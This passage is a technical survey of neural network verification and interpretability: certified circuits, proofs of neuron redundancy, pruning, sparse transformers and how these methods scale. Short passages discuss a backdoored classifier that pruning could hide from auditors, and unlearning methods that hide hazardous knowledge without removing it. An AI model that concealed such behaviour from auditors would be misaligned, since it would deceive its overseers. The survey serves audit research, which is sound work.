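The main experiments used the α,β-CROWN verifier on four small image networks. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they covered GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and TaxiNet, which predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images. Hadad and colleagues searched for at least 100 circuits per network, each for a batch of three inputs. They ran the greedy search twice per batch, once testing the circuit only on the three inputs and once requiring a proof for their whole neighbourhoods. These are the results for input robustness with zero patching:

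| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 72 filters | 34 neurons | 48 filters | 8 filters |
| Maximum change per pixel | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Output tolerance | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.92 |
| Sampled circuits that held over the region | 46.5% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Certified circuits that held | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean size, sampled | 16.5 | 12.6 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
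| Mean size, certified | 19.2 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Mean time, sampled | 0.23 s | 0.31 s | 0.11 s | 0.01 s |
| Mean time, certified | 2,971 s | 612 s | 991 s | 180 s |

The 100% figures follow from the method, which removes a component only after proving it redundant. The experiment shows that the certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, though they take thousands of times longer to find. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out while checking a sampled circuit.

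Despite their low scores, the sampled circuits may be close to passing. A greedy search removes components for as long as the error on the samples stays below the tolerance, so it often stops with the error just under the tolerance, and a tiny change in the input can then push it over. On GTSRB, the certified circuits needed on average less than one filter more than the sampled ones. Sampling with a slightly stricter tolerance, or on a few altered copies of each image, might have closed much of the gap with little extra computation.

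Classifier results also depend on which outputs the test compares. As with ReluDiff, the table's figures bound the change in only one score, so they don't guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. In another MNIST test, Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. 73% of the sampled circuits met this condition, with an average of 5.2 neurons, while the certified circuits averaged 12.0.

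For patching robustness, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean patching held over the region. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than those found with zero patching (17.0 neurons compared with 20.0), probably because values from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros do. On CIFAR-10, with a tight tolerance of 0.1, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters. The percentages exclude the 31% of CIFAR-10 checks on which the verifier timed out.

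### How local the guarantee is

The proof for each of these circuits covers only three inputs and a small neighbourhood around each. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 neighbourhood allows each pixel to change by about 4 of 255 grey levels. The GTSRB neighbourhood allows about a quarter of a grey level, which is less than the smallest change in an ordinary 8-bit image. A proof for three images of one traffic sign does not cover a fourth image of the same sign.

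Certifying a circuit over a larger neighbourhood generally requires a larger circuit. On MNIST, increasing the maximum change per pixel from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of a certified circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. The share of sampled circuits that held fell from 46% to 0%. At the smaller setting, the certified and sampled circuits were about 90% alike. As the neighbourhood grew, the certified circuits mostly kept the sampled circuits' neurons and added more.

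In the three image networks with filters, only the filters were candidates for removal, so the fully connected layers after them stayed intact. A CIFAR-10 circuit with 19 filters still uses a hidden layer of 100 neurons.

### Proving which pixels suffice

Bassan and colleagues similarly ask which input pixels are enough to guarantee the label if all the others may change slightly. A greedy search starts with every pixel fixed, tries freeing each one in turn, and leaves it free if a verifier proves that the label still can't change. Fixing more pixels only narrows the range of possible images, so this test is always monotonic. One pass therefore gives a subset-minimal set of pixels, but it takes 784 verifier queries for an MNIST image.

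They speed up these queries with the abstract networks of Ladner and Althoff, which replace merged neurons with intervals. For each pixel, they build an abstract network for the region in which this pixel and the already freed pixels may vary, starting with 10% of the original neurons. They free the pixel if the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score. They keep it fixed if a counterexample also changes the original network's label. If the counterexample is spurious, meaning it doesn't change that label, they refine the abstract network by raising its share of neurons by 10 percentage points.

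In the paper's simplified example, a network predicts class 2 for the input (0, 1, 1). When only the third feature is fixed and the others vary from 0 to 1, a heavily merged network bounds the class 1 output between 4 and 28 and the class 2 output between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so the result is inconclusive. With fewer merges, the ranges narrow to 8–22 and 37–55 and no longer overlap, which proves that the third feature suffices for the prediction. Bassan and colleagues note that the merging rule in this example is not sound in general, but their actual method uses a sound rule.

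They compared the method with the same search on the original network:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Average time, with abstraction | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit for the sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels still fixed, original network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels still fixed, with abstraction | 204 | 308 | 231 |

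The images have 784 pixels in MNIST and 1,024 in the other two sets. Given enough time, both searches reach the same set of pixels, so abstraction saves time without improving the final explanation. On CIFAR-10, adjusting the amount of merging made little difference, since an abstract network held at 90% of the neurons left 311 pixels fixed within the time limit.

Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that choose pixels by sampling. Across 100 images per dataset, at most 25% of the Anchors explanations and 22% of the SIS explanations were provably sufficient. The main advantage of Anchors is its speed, at about a second or less per image.

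The proven explanations are also local, because the free pixels could change by at most 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. If no change of that size to the whole image could alter the label, the explanation would contain no pixels. The method therefore identifies pixels that must stay fixed to protect the label from slight noise, and these may differ from the pixels that led the network to choose that label.

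### How hard it is to find circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many circuit problems are hard even without continuous neighbourhoods. They study ordinary feedforward networks with neurons as components, and distinguish local circuits, which match the network on given inputs, from global circuits, which match it on every input.

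Deciding whether a local circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single input. You can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but there are exponentially many candidates. For global circuits, even checking a candidate requires proving that the outputs match on all inputs. This makes the problem complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Σ₂ᵖ covers questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs match?" Searching for a small input-robust circuit is a question of the same form.

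The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow, its weights are small, or the target circuit is small. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Counting the circuits is also hard, so it is difficult to tell in advance whether a search is likely to find one.

A quasi-minimal local circuit, however, takes polynomial time to find. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular greedy methods may succeed because they find circuits of this kind, which can contain many unnecessary components. The gap between local and global problems may also help explain why circuits that look faithful in tests often fail elsewhere. No one yet knows whether a subset-minimal local circuit, with no limit on its size, can always be found quickly.

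These results describe the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

### Guarantees for circuits in transformers

Most research on circuits concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. In a ReLU network each weight is a constant, but a transformer's attention layers compute how much each word should draw on the others by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use ReLUs to express tighter bounds on these products, which lets them apply existing techniques for ReLU networks. They aim to verify robustness, but a certified circuit search would need such bounds too.

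Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reach a transformer language model by certifying something else. Circuit searches usually start from a set of examples of the behaviour, and changing a few examples can change the circuit. Their method deletes examples at random, runs an existing search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps the components that appear in nearly every run. With 99.9% confidence, these components stay in the circuit when someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

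r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, and τ is the share of runs in which a component must appear. The main image experiments use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a bound of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With larger example sets, the guarantees covered up to 59 changes.

On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the stable circuits were much smaller than those from the underlying search alone. In a task that involved working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, the stable circuit kept 12.9% of the model's connections, while the circuit from the search alone kept 30.0%. Both answered every test prompt correctly.

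This guarantee covers the circuit's stability but not its agreement with the model, since a search that always returned the same useless circuit would be perfectly stable. In the image tests, the stable circuits for ImageNet, a large photo collection, scored 95% while the full network scored 78%, so the circuits can't be reproducing the network's behaviour exactly. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so one biased towards that class would score well.

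*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) limits exact verification to the circuit. For example, a solver checks whether a circuit extracted from a transformer makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated domain, or returns an input on which they differ. If the circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic description of it instead. The circuit's attention mechanism can also be replaced with a symbolic program, but this changes the model itself. Proving that a circuit matches a program doesn't show that the full model matches the circuit. Hadad and colleagues certify that second match for small image networks.

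## Whether a smaller equivalent network is easier to audit

An auditor uses software and looks inside a network to decide whether it is fit to use. A smaller equivalent network might be faster to verify and easier for a person to understand, and conclusions about it might also hold for the large network in use. One benefit doesn't guarantee the others. For instance, Elboher and colleagues' most heavily merged networks are very quick to verify, but nobody could learn from their few remaining neurons how the original network chooses an advisory.

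### What carries over to the original

Call the original network f, the smaller one g and the input domain D. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the output can exceed a limit c anywhere in D.

If f and g are exactly equivalent on D, a proof that g stays within the limit also holds for f, and any input in D that breaks the limit for g also breaks it for f. The same is true of every property that depends only on inputs in D and their outputs, including comparisons between inputs. For example, if g always gives the same score to two loan applicants who differ only in age, so does f.

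With ε-equivalence, f(x) lies between g(x) − ε and g(x) + ε, so the auditor needs a margin. Suppose the limit c is 10 and ε is 0.5. If g never exceeds 9.5, f never exceeds 10. If g reaches 10.6 at some input, f is at least 10.1 at that input and breaks the limit. If g's maximum is 9.8, f may or may not break it. Comparisons between two inputs need twice the margin, because f's scores can differ from g's in opposite directions. If g's scores for the two applicants differ by 0.1 and ε is 0.05, f's scores may differ by as much as 0.2.

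With a one-sided bound, a proof that the abstract network stays within a limit also holds for the original network f. If the abstract network exceeds the limit at some input, the auditor has to run f on that input to find out whether f exceeds it too.

| Guarantee on D | If g never exceeds c on D | If g exceeds c at an input x |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | f never exceeds c | f exceeds c at x |
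| ε-equivalence | f never exceeds c + ε | f exceeds c − ε at x |
| ε-equivalence on 99.99% of D | f exceeds c + ε on at most 0.01% of D | Nothing, since x may be exempt |
| g is never below f | f never exceeds c | Nothing |
| Same predicted label | Nothing about f's scores | Nothing about f's scores |

The same-label guarantee means that a proof about one network's labels also holds for the other, such as a proof that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain region.

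Findings about one network are not guaranteed to hold for the other on inputs outside D. For example, the four-neuron network and its reduced version gave very different outputs at x = −2. How much this matters depends on the application. An ordinary image file restricts every pixel to a fixed range, so D can include every image the network could receive. A sensor reading may have no such limit, in which case the engineer has to add a check that rejects values outside D.

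Exact compression preserves all of a network's behaviour on D, including harmful behaviour. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier to label any picture with a small yellow square as "safe". Pictures with the square are in D, so every exactly equivalent network makes the same mistake. This helps an auditor, because compression can't remove the evidence, but it doesn't repair the network.

Pruning based on samples can delete the neurons that respond to the square, because they may never activate on ordinary test images. An auditor who examined only the pruned copy would then wrongly clear the original. Random testing can easily miss neurons that rarely activate, as it missed 15 in the NNSimplify experiments. A smaller ε-equivalent network may also lack a harmful effect that changes the original's output by no more than ε.

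### Claims about mechanism

Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a proof of equivalence doesn't show that they work alike inside. For example, the network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, −x − 1) always outputs −1, so it is exactly equivalent to a network with no hidden neurons and an output bias of −1. An auditor who studied only the small network would wrongly conclude that x plays no part in the original network's computation, when the original computes x and then cancels it.

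The difference matters if anyone changes the original network later. Raising the first term's weight from 1 to 1.1 makes the output −1 + 0.1 × max(0, x), which depends on x. If x were an applicant's age, the auditor would want to know that a small change in a weight could make the decision depend on age.

Some reduction methods guarantee more than equal outputs. With Prabhakar's exact bisimulation, a merged neuron always has the same value as every neuron it replaced. If an auditor finds that a merged neuron is active only for images of sevens, the same is true of each original neuron in its group. Deleting stably inactive neurons also leaves the values of the remaining neurons unchanged on D. The merged weights still don't determine the original ones, because different sets of original weights can produce the same merged weight. A two-copy query that compares only outputs doesn't check the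 values of hidden neurons.

The problem disappears if the engineers deploy the small network. The auditor then examines the deployed network itself, so findings about its mechanism and its behaviour outside D apply directly. The equivalence proof is still useful because it shows that earlier test results for the original remain valid for the small network on D.

### Whether verifiers finish sooner

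Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Enhancing Scalability through Pruning*, measured how pruning affects verification. They trained two classifiers on MNIST, with 112 and 224 hidden neurons, and pruned each by different amounts. The pruning was heuristic. They trained with a penalty that pushes each neuron's scaling factor towards 0, deleted the neurons with the smallest factors, and trained the rest again. They then gave three verifiers about 20 robustness queries for each network, with a limit of ten minutes per query:

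| Hidden neurons | Solved by Marabou (of 19) | Solved by MIPVerify (of 20) | Solved by ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| 44 | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| 55 | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| 83 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 112 (unpruned) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 167 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 224 (unpruned) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pruned network with 111 neurons was about as hard to verify as an unpruned one with 112, so pruning seems to have helped mainly by reducing the number of neurons. Deleting connections while keeping the neurons helped less. With 90% of the weights removed from the 112-neuron network, the three verifiers solved 8, 5 and 14 queries.

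None of these pruned networks is equivalent to its original. The 27-neuron network classified 95.1% of test images correctly, compared with 98.2% before pruning, so pruning must have changed the predicted label for at least 3.1% of the images. Its robustness score under a standard attack fell from 0.322 to 0.170. A property proved for this network therefore might not hold for the original.

A network can become easier to verify without losing any neurons. Guidotti and colleagues also tested a network that they had trained with the strong penalty but not pruned. It still had all 112 neurons, yet ERAN solved all 20 queries and MIPVerify solved 15. The likely reason, based on the solver's logs, is that the verifier can drop a ReLU from the problem if all the weights into or out of it are 0. For these networks, the problem had less than a quarter as many whole-number variables as for the networks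 with pruned weights. This kind of verifier is slowed by the number of ReLUs whose state it can't settle in advance, rather than by the total number of neurons.

Proving neurons redundant can save a verifier only a limited amount of computation. If a verifier can quickly establish that a neuron is stable, it usually does so at the start of each query, so deleting the neuron beforehand saves little. If it can't, proving the neuron redundant takes much of the computation that the smaller network was supposed to save. In the NNSimplify experiments, the 519 queries that timed out used 2,076 hours and removed no neurons. An auditor who later ran 100 queries on each of the 45 networks would have to save about 28 minutes per query just to recover that time.

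The circularity is only partial, however. Bisimulation needs no verifier, and REDNet relies on bounds that take little time to compute. The proof also has to be produced only once, so a developer could do it before release and give the small network to several auditors, each with many queries to run. A certificate would then matter more than speed, because without one the auditors would have to trust the developer's proof.

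The kind of pruning that speeds up verification most also depends on the verifier. ERAN has a faster, incomplete mode that doesn't call a solver. In this mode, it took an average of 2.12 seconds per query on the unpruned 112-neuron network, 0.40 seconds after heavy neuron pruning, and 0.23 seconds after heavy weight pruning. Each weight adds a multiplication to ERAN's calculations, so removing weights saves time even if every neuron stays.

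Heavy pruning also caused numerical problems. Marabou sometimes returned UNSAT immediately, and MIPVerify returned invalid numbers. Guidotti and colleagues suspect that matrices with so many zeros made the calculations unstable, and counted these cases as timeouts. An auditor who accepted such an UNSAT answer might be relying on a false proof.

More recent gains come mostly from temporary abstract networks. In 2025 experiments by Bassan and colleagues, abstraction cut the average time to find a sufficient set of pixels by 36% to 56%. Each of those networks exists only for queries about one image, so they don't give an auditor a permanent smaller model.

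### Whether pruning makes neurons clearer

Prabhakar suggests that a smaller network with a guaranteed bound on its deviation from the original could help explainability, but doesn't test this with people or with any measure of interpretability. Research on ordinary pruning offers some indirect evidence.

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) tests three possibilities. Pruning might make a network easier to interpret by removing unnecessary parameters that obscure a simpler function. It might make the network harder to interpret by leaving less room to represent each concept separately. Or it might make no difference. The paper tests these on ResNet-50, a large image classifier, with a method called network dissection. For each of 2,048 filters in the later layers, the method finds the parts of an image where the filter is most active and compares them with regions that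 people have labelled, such as "grass" or "wheel". A filter counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the combined area, which is a fairly loose standard.

They then pruned the network by magnitude, removing 20% of the remaining weights at a time and retraining after each round. The number of interpretable filters stayed about the same while at least 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable filters were still interpretable, and about 70% of those, or a little over half of the original set, still matched the same concept.

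This result supports the view that pruning makes no difference to interpretability, but the experiment removed weights and kept every filter. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole filters might give different results. If the deleted filters had never been necessary, the network would be just as interpretable, but a higher percentage of its filters would be interpretable.

Deleting provably inactive neurons can raise the share of neurons that are interpretable without making any neuron easier to interpret. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, of which 40 are interpretable, 20 never activate and 40 are obscure. Deleting the inactive neurons raises the interpretable share from 40% to 50%. The auditor has 20 fewer neurons to examine, but the 40 obscure ones are as hard to explain as before.

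Pruning may also make a network's connections more modular. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) defines a module as a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest of the network. It found that training and pruning made small image classifiers more modular, and often more modular than random networks with the same distribution of weights. However, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

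### Training for few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict Python code and tried to make them easier to understand by limiting their connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to 0. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

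One study of sparse models measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that performs it well, with everything outside the circuit held at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

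One circuit closes strings using 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer contains one neuron that detects quotation marks and another whose sign shows whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Even circuits this small took the researchers about a day each to interpret by hand, and they had chosen three that looked simple.

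Another circuit detects nested lists. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and confirmed that the model often fails to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness. An auditor could hope for this kind of finding, though only a test, not a proof, showed that it carried over to other models.

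Having fewer neurons may not make a network easier to audit. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and more interpretable. The larger model had more neurons, with fewer connections each. Merging neurons does the opposite, because a merged neuron can inherit the connections of every neuron in its group.

In a few cases, Gao and colleagues removed components that seemed to duplicate others and rescaled the rest to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition, a proposed arrangement in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations. Two neurons might look identical on one task but behave differently on another. A redundancy proof could help this kind of research by showing that the neurons are equal or proportional throughout a domain, which would settle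 the doubt for that domain.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding from circuits to single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, a far larger share than in dense models, and the zero weights need no explanation.

Training sparse models has a drawback for auditing, because an auditor usually has to examine a dense network that someone else has already trained. Gao and colleagues also say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They tried training a sparse model to imitate a dense one, using simple functions to translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. Their results are preliminary, and no proof bounds the difference between the two models.

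### Understanding as a route to shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual order by first working out how a network functions and then using that knowledge to prove something about it with less computation. They studied 151 very small transformers, each with one attention layer, that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of inputs.

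The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of how the network works. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues studied the network's internal computation. They found that it attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, that it copies whichever number it attends to, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters.

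The second proof uses the way attention averages its inputs. It shows that the network can be wrong on a sequence only if it is also wrong on a simpler one, made from the same numbers but with at most three distinct values, so it is enough to check the simpler sequences. A third type of proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the numbers, which makes it possible to group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

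| Proof | Computation (basic operations) | Unexplained dimensions | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Small numbers grouped, simpler bounds | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and gives up less than five percentage points. "Unexplained dimensions" is the paper's measure of how much remains to be understood. It counts the free values still needed to describe the network if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Shorter proofs generally left fewer unexplained dimensions. Part of that relationship is built into the measure, since a proof with fewer free values to check takes less computation. The relationship is also imperfect, since one of the other proofs used more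 understanding than the 70.2% one, leaving 2¹² unexplained dimensions, but took slightly more computation.

The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum of two quantities that depend on a shared value. Suppose the quantities are y and 10 − y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0. Gross and colleagues move the part that depends on y from one quantity to the other before taking the minimum, which gives the exact answer of 10 in this example. Differential verification gains precision in much the same way, by tracking what two quantities have in common.

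The proofs can also be used to test an explanation. Some of them approximate the network's attention pattern by its single largest component, which is more accurate the more that component outweighs the others. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted this description more closely. For the method with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

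Anything the explanation leaves out has to be treated as worst-case noise. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the proven error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the accuracy bound useless. Lahav and Katz had the same difficulty with their straight-line replacements. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

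Their experiment covers a toy task on one-layer networks, and they say that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. But it suggests comparing explanations of a network by proof length instead of counting neurons. If one explanation yields a shorter proof of the same bound than another, it captures more of the structure that matters for that bound.

### What neuron count leaves out

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish several measures of an explanation's simplicity, including the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They call the first "slippery" because it isn't always clear what to count, and because a very complex object counts the same as a very simple one. Neuron count has both problems. They consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take into account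 many of the qualities that make an explanation good.

Bollig's two networks for finding a maximum, for example, have the same number of neurons, but one is much harder to read.

Removing a neuron can make a network harder to understand. Suppose a hidden neuron adds the speeds of two aircraft and feeds five outputs. The sum is always positive, so the neuron is stably active, and shortcut connections from the inputs to the outputs can replace it exactly. But the neuron had 7 weights (2 incoming and 5 outgoing), while the shortcuts need 2 × 5 = 10. The auditor can no longer find combined speed in a single neuron and has to recognize it from a pattern in the ten new weights.

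In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers have believed. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and the figures depend on what counts as one job.

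The experiments on vision models bear more directly on size. Cammarata retrained an early image classifier, InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Newer design features made 99% to 100% of that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly understandable. In smaller versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If this holds generally, approximate merging would give an auditor broader categories but not clearer ones. Broader categories might be enough to check whether a network recognises vehicles, but not to find out why it mistakes one model of car for another.

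Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John of the Bible's fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

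They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although these neurons tend to represent related concepts. Removing one neuron at a time could therefore make many of them seem unnecessary, even though together they hold the fact. These overlapping contributions are part of the explanation for an auditor who wants to know how the model arrives at an answer.

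Another candidate measure is how many neurons matter for a single input. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a language model that sends each piece of text through only some of its groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these groups to 0 at each step raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. This suggests that someone tracing one decision could ignore most of the neurons. Different neurons are weak on different inputs, though, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of them are redundant.

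Auditing becomes harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) studied 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each piece of text rose about twentyfold.

Other researchers doubt that understandable neurons would solve the larger problem. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internals. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability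 team priorities update*, says that the team's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Having fewer neurons helps answer such a question only if the remaining ones are easier to interpret.

### Marking redundant neurons without removing them

Reduction spares an auditor from studying neurons that do nothing, which could save substantial effort if a simple circuit takes a day to understand. But the auditor can get much of this benefit from the proofs alone. If the proofs show that neuron 17 is always off on D and that neurons 4 and 9 always have the same value, the auditor can skip neuron 17 and study the other two together. Because the auditor is still studying the original network, the findings apply to it directly.

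A list of proofs is less convenient when reductions build on one another. In Prabhakar's example, b₁ and b₂ are equal only because a₁ and a₂ are, and in a deep network such chains could become very long. Some removals can't be expressed as facts about single neurons. Lahav and Katz prove that a set of neurons can be removed together without changing any label, but this doesn't show what each neuron does. In these cases the smaller network may be the clearest way to present the result.

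However, an auditor may need the neurons that a reduction would delete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the earlier version. Reducing the two versions separately could merge different neurons in each and break this correspondence. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide it rather than remove it. If D contained only inputs on which the knowledge stays hidden, an equivalent network might lack that knowledge, and auditing it would not reveal what the original still contains. Adding inputs that reveal the knowledge to D would prevent this, but the auditor may not know which inputs those are.

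The savings are also modest so far. Without slicing, an auditor of an ACAS Xu network would have to examine about 288 of its 300 neurons. With slicing, the auditor would have to examine thousands of small networks. Some MNIST networks can lose about 20% of their neurons and remain exactly equivalent, a reduction that might be large enough for a person to notice.

None of the studies described here tested whether auditors understand a provably equivalent smaller network better than the original. A fair test would plant a known fault inside the domain, reduce the network exactly, give each version to a separate group of auditors, and compare how often and how quickly they find the fault. A third group should receive the original network with its redundant neurons marked, to separate the benefit of knowing which neurons are redundant from the benefit of removing them.

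## How the methods scale

Proofs of redundancy have worked on networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, while current language models have billions of parameters. The largest networks so far are:

| Method | Size | Inputs | Time | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stability query per neuron (NNSimplify) | 300 neurons | 5 | Up to 4 hours per query | 4% |
| One search for all stable neurons (ISA) | 1,600 neurons | 784 | Minutes, with a 3-hour limit | About 20% |
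| Slicing the input domain | 300 neurons | 5 | Up to 4 hours per query | 82.5% in each sub-domain |
| Merging neurons with similar weights | 400 or more neurons | 784 | 1 to 2 seconds | Up to 55%, checked only on test images |
| Abstraction and refinement (NARv) | 600 neurons | 3,072 | 1-hour limit on ACAS Xu | 10% to 30% on ACAS Xu |
| Differential verification of a pruned copy | 10,240 neurons | 1,024, with 30 varying | 30-minute limit on 4,096 neurons (ReluDiff) | Up to 15%, by ordinary pruning |
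| Certified circuits | 72 filters | 3,072 | 50 minutes per circuit | 73% |

The sizes are hard to compare because the proofs cover very different sets of inputs. ISA's proofs hold for every image with pixel values from 0 to 1, while the proofs for 10,240 neurons let only 30 pixels vary around a given image. In general, the methods reach larger networks by covering fewer inputs.

A proof about a transformer has to cover more values than the network has neurons, because a transformer runs each feedforward neuron once for every token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 36,864 neurons in its feedforward layers, less than four times as many as the largest network in the table, but a proof about texts of eight tokens has to cover 294,912 neuron values.

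### The number of queries and the cost of each

A greedy circuit search on the CIFAR-10 network needs 72 tests, which took Hadad and colleagues about 41 seconds each on average. At that rate, one pass over the feedforward neurons of GPT-2 Small would take about 18 days, which is feasible. The main obstacle is that each query would take far longer on a larger network, given the exponential worst case. More machines help with independent stability queries, but less with a greedy search, where each test depends on what the earlier ones removed.

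Running time limited the size of the networks in ISA's experiments. Serra and colleagues kept doubling the width or adding layers until most runs on at least one MNIST architecture hit the three-hour limit. They say their approach is not applicable to very large networks because it relies on a MILP solver.

Proving that a neuron is stable is much harder than disproving it. ISA certifies all its remaining candidates in one final search, so if that search runs out of time, none of them has a proof, even if all of them are stable. Testing one neuron at a time is slower but keeps every proof completed before time runs out. On a larger network, ISA could quickly reduce the list to a few hundred likely candidates and then never certify any of them.

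### What verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 16 main benchmarks, with nine more in a separate track. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Each benchmark counted equally, for a maximum of 1,600 points. The top four in the main track were:

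| Verifier | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 |

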